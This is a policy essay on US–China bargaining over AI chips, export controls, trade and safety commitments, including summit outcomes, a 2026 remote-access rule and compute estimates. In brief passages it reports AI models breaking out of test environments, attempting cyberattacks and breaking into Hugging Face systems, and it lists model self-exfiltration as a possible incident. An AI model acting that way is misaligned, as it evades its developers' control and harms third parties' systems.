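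Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, had a more modest outcome. The two governments agreed to an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists trade and AI as separate outcomes, the fifth and seventh of eight. The trade outcome covers a new trade council, an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the truce. Neither this list nor its English version, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), mentions chips.

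The American account put the AI items in similar terms, except that Trump insists on calling the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An incident channel resembles the accident agreement in the invented example. But a channel that obliges nobody to report anything is easy to accept, so agreeing to it is weak evidence of what either government would concede.

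Benefit sharing also made little progress. Xi said at the White House that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he would "rather not integrate", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also ruled out slowing American development.

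The same governments did link promises on other issues, but neither said that a promise about AI depended on another promise. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* describes how Chinese officials in May paired aircraft purchases with a continued American supply of engines and parts. VOA reported that before the next summit, Beijing tied larger purchases of American farm goods to the promised tariff cuts.

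### The November rule

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Washington closed much of the rental route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November and, unusually, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met, according to Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

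An exporter now needs a licence to send covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Data centres that share workloads count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Operators that use the chips only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, can claim an exemption.

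Lawyers disputed how new this was. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered chips used for such services in China. Chinese companies that thought they were renting lawfully will see the change as a loss, even if Washington says the rule is not new.

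The rule also gave Washington a new bargaining position with other governments. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how much it helps with American enforcement, so a government can improve its companies' chances of getting a licence by policing diversion. The week before the rule, Malaysia said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. As in the Gulf, Washington is using access to chips to get help keeping them away from China, and it has not asked these five countries for anything on AI safety.

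Bessent pushed hardest for the rule and was also leading the AI talks with China. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Lutnick had wanted a less restrictive approach, and that Trump's advisers had delayed action for months to protect relations with Xi. American officials told the paper that export controls were not up for negotiation with the Chinese, but the administration only partly kept to this. Trump put off tougher limits before leaving for China, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". He adjusted the timing of chip controls to suit his diplomacy but did not ask for a Chinese safety commitment in return.

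### What Shenzhen produced

Bessent had set out plans for Shenzhen in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, and to make progress on the direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was working yet.

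Chips were among the most closely watched subjects before Trump and Xi met on 19 November. They did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese readout, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and the White House had not yet published its own account. The leaders may have discussed chips in private. Xi's remark that the two countries should manage their unresolved differences constructively probably referred to the new rule. Trump had told Fox News that week that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If Beijing can get the chips by waiting, it has less reason to promise anything in exchange for them.

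The main AI result became public the next day, when Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. He added that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese readout did include Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control.

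In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that understanding, which was narrower and easier to interpret than the later one in Shenzhen. The United States had not relaxed its chip controls to get it, and tightened them about two weeks later.

Beijing protested against the November rule and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 10 January 2027, when the rest of the truce was due to expire. A Chinese airline subsidiary also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, thought Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while leaving itself a way to escalate "if Washington's next chip move goes further".

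Trump and Xi had planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. That meeting was still about ten days away on 4 December, according to CNA's *Putin not expected to attend G20 talks in Florida*. RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* reported that Trump said China would be represented but did not say at what level.

### Which promises depended on which

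The exchanges differ a great deal in what Washington could withhold after a breach.

| Exchange | What Washington released | What it got or asked for | What it could do about a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf licences, 2024–25 | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | Protection against diversion; investment in the United States | Refuse later licences |
| H20, 2025 | A return to earlier sales | Rare earths, then 15 per cent of revenue | Restore the controls, as Beijing could with its own |
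| H200, from December 2025 | A much stronger chip | 25 per cent of revenue; screening of users | Refuse later licences |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No chips | Talks and a promise to communicate | Nothing agreed |
| Human involvement in military decisions, 2026 | No chips | A spoken understanding | Nothing agreed |

The Gulf agreements come closest to packages, although their parts are spread over company contracts, licences and government announcements that nobody has to accept as a whole. The exchange of the H20 for rare earths and the truce at Busan were both linkage by pressure across a relationship, like Nixon's trade of a conference for troop talks. With the H200, Washington attached conditions to a sale, but the Chinese government made no public promises.

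The AI results of 2026 were announced together with trade results, not given in exchange for access to chips. The clearest evidence is that Beijing stayed in the AI talks in November, when the new rule would have given it a reason to withdraw if it had seen the talks as part of such an exchange. The AI promises were so light, though, that Beijing lost little by keeping them. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, also thought the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had made AI safety talks less likely, because Beijing could see the infighting in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

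China's commerce ministry linked chips to the trade truce when it said that the November rule violated understandings between the two leaders. The truce covers tariffs, minerals and blacklists, and neither government has made an AI safety commitment part of it.

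## Whether to tie AI safety to chips and trade

Americans who write about AI policy disagree about whether Washington should bargain for such a commitment. Some would offer chips or a share of AI's benefits. Others would threaten to cut back what China gets until it agreed to slow down. A third group wants to keep safety talks separate from trade, and a fourth would keep the chips from China whatever Beijing promised. They often have different commitments in mind. A government gives up little by comparing methods for testing models, but "pacing", a joint slowdown in the most advanced development, could keep it from reaching the position it hopes for.

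### Benefits for commitments

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The coalition would attract members by sharing benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation" (as quoted in *Sharing the AI Windfall*). The title *Chips for Peace* echoes Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

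Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, drew the same comparison in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted democracies to use what he called a stick, keeping chips from their adversaries and building military superiority, and a carrot, giving the countries that supported them a share in AI's benefits. He hoped the adversaries would eventually accept the same terms and give up competing. In both schemes, friendly governments would write the terms and China could accept them later, which makes the schemes closer to the diffusion rule than to Helsinki.

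*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on an AI governance newsletter, extends the idea to direct deals with rivals. Washington could give a competitor narrow AI models that are useful mainly for defence, in exchange for promises to stop some high-risk development and not to steal the weights of American models. The post distinguishes benefit sharing, such as money or supervised use of a model, from power sharing, such as a say in controlling the most advanced models. Only power sharing would significantly change the balance of power. The author doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing its most advanced systems.

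At Helsinki, the West granted recognition at once and then waited for the visas. In this trade the order would be reversed, and China would have to restrain its laboratories first and receive the benefits later, from a country that might by then be strong enough to break its word with few consequences. The post suggests penalties fixed in advance and steps that either side can undo, so that China would halt a project without dismantling it. It acknowledges that these measures may fail once one country is far enough ahead.

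Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, call for an "AI deal" with China but don't propose offering chips or benefits in exchange. They think China will build very powerful AI in any case. It has the engineers and lacks only computing power, and export controls can delay its access to that but not block it indefinitely. Under the deal, the two countries would keep competing but agree on guardrails against catastrophe and check each other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Washington would mainly contribute by reassuring Beijing that it does not mean to undermine Communist Party rule. Brezhnev had wanted similar reassurance about human contacts. This would not require the US to give up any chips, but Beijing would have little way to check whether the reassurance was sincere.

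### The threat of throttling

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal "that puts them permanently in second place". It concludes that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. That could mean restricting chips, rented computing power or trade more widely.

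An invented example shows why a threat might be necessary. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth +4 to each country because it removes a shared danger. It also preserves the American lead, which is worth +5 to the United States and -5 to China if China would otherwise expect to catch up. In total, the slowdown is worth +9 to the United States and -1 to China, so China refuses. The United States could add a concession worth +2 to China, which would bring China to +1. Or it could threaten to cut off something worth 3 to China, which would then do better to accept the slowdown at -1 than to refuse it at -3.

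Either a deal or a threat could produce a signature, but a government that gains from a deal has a reason to keep it, while one that signed under threat has a reason to cheat once the threat weakens. Beijing must also believe both that Washington would carry out the threat and that it would drop the threat if China complied. It is hard to make both believable. If throttling China hurts the United States, Beijing may doubt that it will happen. If Washington wants to throttle China anyway to lengthen its lead, Beijing has less reason to think that complying would end the threat. The Jackson-Vanik conditions long outlasted the problem they addressed. Six weeks after Salib and Goldstein's article, the November rule restricted rented computing power without naming any safety commitment that would restore it.

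Beijing can make threats of its own, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, also points to the many Chinese components in American data centres. If Beijing expects Washington to back down for fear of Chinese retaliation, it can ignore the American threat.

### A separate track

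In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the official AI dialogue to involve no negotiation. Technical officials would meet regularly to compare how they test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or make errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither government would make its safeguards depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this arrangement "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

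MacCarthy and Schonander reject a deal in which Washington would allow China more powerful chips and China would restrain its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese companies have built their strategy on such models, so Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attack on its competitiveness. They would also leave out Chinese access to American models. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Anthropic's Mythos, which finds unknown flaws in software, and the analyst Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. If Triolo is right, supervised access to an advanced model, one of the obvious benefits to share, would be about as hard to offer as the best chips.

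Their precedent is the statement by Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons. In their account, each government had its own reasons for the policy, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it.

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) also rejects "some package deal" in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. She thinks neither side should trade tariff truces or chip access for promises about risks that cross borders. Instead, she wants each government to know enough about the other's fears, and what it is doing about them, that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. Linkage theory supports her view for agreements that both sides would sign anyway. In the earlier example, the two sides lost an accident agreement worth (+2, +2) when the East tied it to full recognition.

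Safety talks that exclude chips and trade can still be ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants export controls off the agenda, but he wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect from the talks. With chips and trade excluded, Washington could offer only limits on its own AI in return for Chinese restraint, and modest limits may not be enough.

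### Keeping the lead

Others think an American lead is the best protection and that selling chips would reduce it. Bessent told a New York audience in June 2026 that the biggest AI risk for America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he presented competition and safety talks as compatible, saying that both countries needed to prevent misunderstandings but should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times.

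In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since China would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". He says Washington should refuse to sell China advanced chips, stop chip smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Trump also wants to stay ahead but has rejected a slowdown, so the two agree on much of the policy though they disagree about what the lead is for.

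The Chinese AI researcher Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian infers from their policies that they would always prefer a larger one. This is a serious objection to Amodei's plan, because the slowdown that justifies the controls might never come. It also affects bargaining, since if no lead is large enough, Washington never has any computing power to spare for a trade.

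Withholding may also backfire. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls make Chinese AI companies more dependent on state resources, and so more inclined to follow the state's priorities. Once a government has withheld something, it also can no longer threaten to do so. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) suggested that Washington might have left rented computing power unregulated partly to keep leverage for later. The November rule used much of that leverage, though Washington could regain some of it through licences.

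### How Beijing interprets the proposals

Chinese officials have responded to calls for a slowdown with suspicion. On 14 September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Two days later Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* quoted Chinese experts who thought that American companies and officials shared the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said of the companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, described talk of runaway AI as a story that protects investors whose huge spending has not yet bought a decisive advantage.

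Global Times is a state newspaper and chooses experts who fit the state's position, so the article is better evidence of Beijing's public line than of its private deliberations. But the suspicion has a basis in what Americans have written. Amodei called for pacing and for tighter chip controls in the same essay. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* explains why Beijing would see a slowdown as a limit on China's progress. China's models are getting closer to the American ones, and it is adding electricity generation much faster, so a freeze would come just as its advantages began to matter.

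The fear extends to the safety talks. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase that could apply to American export controls. Beijing prefers forums where it helps write the rules, and it has backed two United Nations initiatives and a new World AI Cooperation Organization, founded on 29 July 2026.

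Beijing itself links AI safety to chips and trade in its complaints. The Chinese account of the 2024 talks in Geneva recorded a protest against American restrictions on China's AI, and in 2026 the commerce ministry tied chips to the trade truce. But Chinese officials have not publicly named a safety commitment that they would exchange for chips. An American offer of computing power would at least answer the charge that safety is a pretext for containment, since a government set on containment would not make it. Beijing might equally conclude that Washington did not take the danger of AI seriously if it was willing to sell AI's main input.

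The Soviet precedent does not help the case for a similar deal with China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, an American advocate of an AI deal, recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear co-ordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but anyone who thinks this way will be wary of Helsinki too, despite what Moscow gained from it in 1975.

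### Whether Beijing wants the chips enough

Chinese companies want American computing power badly. Their leading laboratories still rely on Nvidia chips for their best models, especially in the intensive early stage of training, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Some Chinese firms rent computing power abroad. Tencent, for example, reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan, according to Chris Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. Hong Kong's index of technology shares fell 13 per cent in two weeks around the time of the new rule, according to Mint's *US officials keen to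 squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*, though the Nvidia scandal was also in the news.

Chinese companies would use the chips, but their government would have to make the safety commitment, and the weak orders for the H200 suggest that it is willing to let its companies go without them. At Helsinki, Brezhnev was the one who most wanted the summit, and he could order concessions on visas himself.

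*Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group analysis by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two American policies. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies rent computing power through the large American cloud providers. Under the strict one, Washington enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

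| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The ratios also indicate what access would be worth to China. If the American total in 2030 is about the same under either policy, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking would leave Chinese firms with roughly three and a half times as much computing power under the transactional policy as under the strict one. With fast growth, they would have only about two thirds more. American chips are worth most to Beijing if its own industry disappoints. A leader who is confident in Huawei will offer little for them now, and less later if he is right. Bahr's leverage also weakened as the conference approached.

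Goujon and Reynolds compare only quantities of computing power, not effects on safety. They estimate the size of the concession under their transactional policy, but that policy includes no Chinese promise in return. They also find that both policies depend on stopping smuggling and unregulated renting. That makes sense for a safety bargain too, because China would have little reason to make promises for computing power it could get anyway. They expect that fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably produce an inconsistent mix of the two policies, while China keeps building its own industry.

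Two events in 2027 should make Beijing's preferences clearer. One is the mid-February deadline for licensing overseas data centres. If Chinese orders for the H200 rise after it, the government's restraint depended on having a better alternative abroad. The other is the performance of V5, the next main model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which is reportedly training on Huawei chips. If V5 comes close to the best American models, offers of American computing power will win fewer concessions than they would today. Only a real offer of Blackwell chips or secure remote access in exchange for a stated commitment would show what Beijing would agree to.

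### Whether payment feeds the danger

A government that trades AI chips for safety commitments gives the other side the main ingredient of the technology it fears. Governments made a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of it. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

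In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear co-operation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. China certainly believes it faces security threats, so it resembles the recipients that should worry a supplier most.

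Governments that already wanted a bomb may have sought civilian help for that reason, in which case the help did not create the ambition. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the link between civilian programmes and weapons is much weaker than people think. He says a civilian programme makes a secret weapons project easier for outsiders to notice and gives the country something to lose if its suppliers impose sanctions. Only North Korea has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and gone on to test one.

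These findings apply unevenly to chips. Inspectors can measure nuclear material, and the uranium fuel in most power stations needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. But the same cluster of chips can run a hospital's software one week and train a dangerous model the next. Also, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave civilian technology to smaller countries but offered each other no such benefits for staying out of the arms race.

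Miller's second mechanism does suggest that rented computing power would be a better offer. An American cloud company can cut off a customer's access at any time, so the recipient still has something to lose. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists other ways to limit the risk, such as offering older or narrower models, or computing power that can run existing models but not train new ones. Each restriction makes the offer safer but less valuable to a government that wants to catch up. Brundage and Werner would add that China will get the computing power eventually, so a sale mostly changes when that happens. That is less reassuring if the next few years are the dangerous ones.

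The main uncertainty is whether a supplier can tell what a customer is training without access to its secrets. Governments could test this by having American cloud companies try to distinguish training from ordinary use by Chinese customers, who might try to disguise it. They would learn more from that trial than from studying more nuclear cases. If the suppliers failed, offering computing power in exchange for safety commitments would be hard to defend.

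### Whether a trade quarrel would stop safety talks

Beijing has suspended talks on shared dangers before. It broke off climate talks and several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It did so even though climate change and nuclear war threaten China too.

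Both quarrels were about Taiwan, however, and the record on trade is different. The Geneva talks on AI went ahead on 14 May 2024, the day Biden announced large tariffs on Chinese electric cars and other goods. MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion then veered into politics and trade. They blame the make-up of the delegations, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2026 Beijing stayed in the AI dialogue despite the new chip rule, which supports McGuire's view that tighter export controls need not prevent co-operation on safety. This evidence is thin, because neither round of talks required much of either side.

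Linkage has already deterred Washington from penalising China. Fearing that it would upset the trade truce, the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions in 2025 that would have answered Chinese cyber-espionage, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). Washington would be similarly hesitant to enforce a safety commitment inside the truce. If it found that a Chinese laboratory had broken its promises, it would have to decide whether complaining was worth risking its supply of rare earths. Western governments risked less by complaining about visas after Helsinki, since frontiers were already recognised and trade went on.

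The expiry of the truce in January 2027 will test whether the safety talks can stay separate from trade. If the two governments let the truce lapse or fight over chips, but their AI experts still meet and share test results, the separate track is stronger than its critics think. If Beijing cancels the meetings, it will have linked safety to trade regardless of what Washington wanted, and the Americans would have less reason to keep their own bargaining tools out of the talks.

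### Safety without payment

Sheehan expects each government to act on safety out of self-interest, and there is some evidence of this in China. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a group that follows AI safety there. The number of Chinese papers published each month on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. Chinese researchers evidently don't need American chips to take an interest in safety, though companies short of money and computing power may still skip the evaluations.

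Self-interest is enough reason for a country to take precautions that mostly protect itself. A government gains from testing its own models, guarding their weights and keeping soldiers in charge of weapons even if its rival does none of this. Offering chips or trade benefits for such promises would be wasteful and would encourage the other side to withhold them. This is the strongest argument for keeping safety talks separate from chips and trade, and it applies to nearly everything on the agenda of the current dialogue.

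It does not cover pacing, where a country that slows down alone falls behind and its rival gets part of the benefit. A joint slowdown avoids that, but China may still refuse one that keeps it in second place, as in the example where the slowdown was worth -1 to China. Its decision depends on how large Beijing thinks the danger is. If it valued removing the danger at +6 instead of +4, the slowdown would be worth +1 to China, and Washington would not have to add a concession or a threat. Convincing evidence of danger can therefore replace a concession or threat, and sharing test results is one way to provide it.

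So far the evidence of danger has not been convincing enough to win either government's support for a slowdown. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which drew attention in both the United States and China. Two months later, on the same day, Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown. If China delayed or withdrew a leading open-source model on safety grounds, at a commercial cost and without an American concession, that would be the clearest sign that Beijing's estimate of the danger had changed.

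## Drawing up an AI package

If Washington decided to link chips and safety, despite the argument that both governments would take many precautions anyway, its officials would have to choose what to offer, which promises to ask for in return, and how to respond if Beijing broke them. The Final Act did not specify a response to broken promises. An AI package would need to settle one in advance, because what Washington offers can itself add to the danger.

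### What to pay with

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues divide benefit sharing into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They write mostly about poorer countries and warn that programmes aimed at a rival would face greater political and security obstacles. Anyone drafting a package for a rival has to know who wants each benefit, how fast the provider can cut it off, and how much it adds to dangerous capability.

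| Payment | How fast the payer can stop it | What it adds to dangerous capability | Who values it most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shipped chips | Future shipments only | A lot, for as long as the chips work | Governments that want computing power on their own soil |
| Rented computing power | Within hours | As much as shipped chips, but only while access lasts | Companies short of chips |
| Access to a model on the provider's computers | At once | Depends on the model; users can misuse it or train their own models on its answers | Companies and public services without a model as good |
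| A model to download | Never | Lasting, since users can remove its safeguards | Developers who want independence |
| Money or services | At the next instalment | Little directly, though money can buy chips | Poorer countries |
| A place in a joint facility | When the host closes it, though visitors keep what they learned | Depends on who chooses the work | Middle-sized powers that cannot afford their own |

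Providers can rent out computing power in several forms, including bare machines, on which customers run whatever software they like, and ready-made tools for building applications. An advanced laboratory would much prefer bare machines, but the provider can see less of what customers do with them.

Ordinary access to American models would not tempt China much, because Chinese laboratories already publish strong models. China would want access to the most capable systems, which the United States is least willing to share. The United States could safely offer money, but China doesn't need it. Promises of money are also unreliable. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid, 0.7 per cent of national income.

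Some services also protect the country that provides them. The United States already gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, and sharing software that detects disease outbreaks could protect the provider in a similar way. These services are cheap and fairly safe to offer, but a government that benefits from providing them cannot credibly threaten to stop.

A joint laboratory would be the hardest of these to arrange between rivals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that partners could use shared computing power for harmful projects or hide a backdoor in shared systems. Rented computing power is therefore the best main benefit to offer. Chinese companies want it, and Washington can withdraw it. The amount matters because, in some models of AI competition that Dennis and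 colleagues cite, helping a lagging country catch up can encourage it to race.

### What 100,000 chips can do

Take 100,000 chips of the H200's class. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, or a thousand trillion. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that they reach 30 per cent of full speed. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^19 operations a second.

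Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, then the largest known training run. At 3 × 10^19 operations per second, a run of that size would take roughly 190 days.

The 30 per cent figure is cautious. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time, which 100,000 chips would supply in 103 days. For the two estimates to agree, xAI's chips must have run at more than half their full speed. Both estimates rest on vague public statements by the company, so a range of three to seven months is safer than a single number.

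The table applies the 30 per cent assumption to runs of other sizes and shows how long each run would take on 760 chips, roughly the number that a foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule.

| Training run | 100,000 chips | 760 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 operations, where the European Union's AI Act presumes a serious risk | 4 days | 1.4 years |
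| 10^26, where President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report | 39 days | 14 years |
| 5 × 10^26, Grok 4 | 193 days | 70 years |
| 10^27 | 386 days | 139 years |
| 10^28 | 10.6 years | About 1,400 years |

This many chips would let a Chinese company repeat the largest known training run of 2025, but not match the American frontier of 2027. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run in mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, which would take 100,000 H200s more than two and a half years. This comparison understates the chips' value, because training methods improve and the same number of operations produces a better model each year.

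It would be a large addition for China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts China's computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 231,000 H100s and that of the United States at 1,079,000. These figures come from a count of known AI supercomputers, which misses a lot of computing power in both countries, so the real increase for China would be smaller than the 43 per cent they imply.

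The main difference between shipping and renting chips appears after a breach. Suppose Beijing breaks its promises on day 90 and Washington responds the same day. By then, either shipped or rented chips would have done 47 per cent of a training run the size of Grok 4's. Shipped chips would finish the run 103 days later, while work on rented chips would stop. The customer could keep a copy of the half-trained model and continue elsewhere, so cutting access is not a complete remedy, but the customer would need to find another 100,000 chips.

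Letting Chinese companies rent chips would also cost Washington very little money, because the companies would pay the rent. Epoch's figures for Grok 4 imply a price of about $2 an hour for each H100, so 100,000 chips would cost them about $1.75 billion a year. Washington would, however, give up part of its lead by allowing the rentals.

### What each side could check

| Commitment | What outsiders can check today | By what means | Would a rival do it unpaid? |
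| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | Whether a government reported an incident that later became public | News, victims' accounts, intelligence | Probably, if the harm crosses borders |
| Tests before release | Whether developers published results, and whether a released model gives similar ones | Reading reports, repeating tests | Mostly |
| Protection of model weights | Very little | Audits by someone both sides trust | Yes, for weights it wants to keep secret |
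| Human control of force | Published military rules, but not individual decisions | Reading the rules, watching exercises | Both governments already say they agree |
| Limits on training | Where large data centres are, but not what they are computing | Satellite images, electricity use, records of chip sales | No |

Nobody can check incident reports until the parties agree on what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work on a common definition, but the two governments don't yet use the same name for the technology. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, establish a channel for "SI incidents" in Washington's version and for "AI incidents" in Beijing's. Diplomats can accept that difference in a telephone line, but not in a duty whose breach has consequences. A drafter could avoid the problem by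 listing specific events, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control or AI agents attacking computers in the other country.

A government could still hide an accident inside a laboratory. But neither government seems to need anything in return for setting up the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in September.

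Tests can show less than people hope. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score. They quote the British government's AI Security Institute, which says that tests cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer hard questions about biology is probably no help to someone making a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous.

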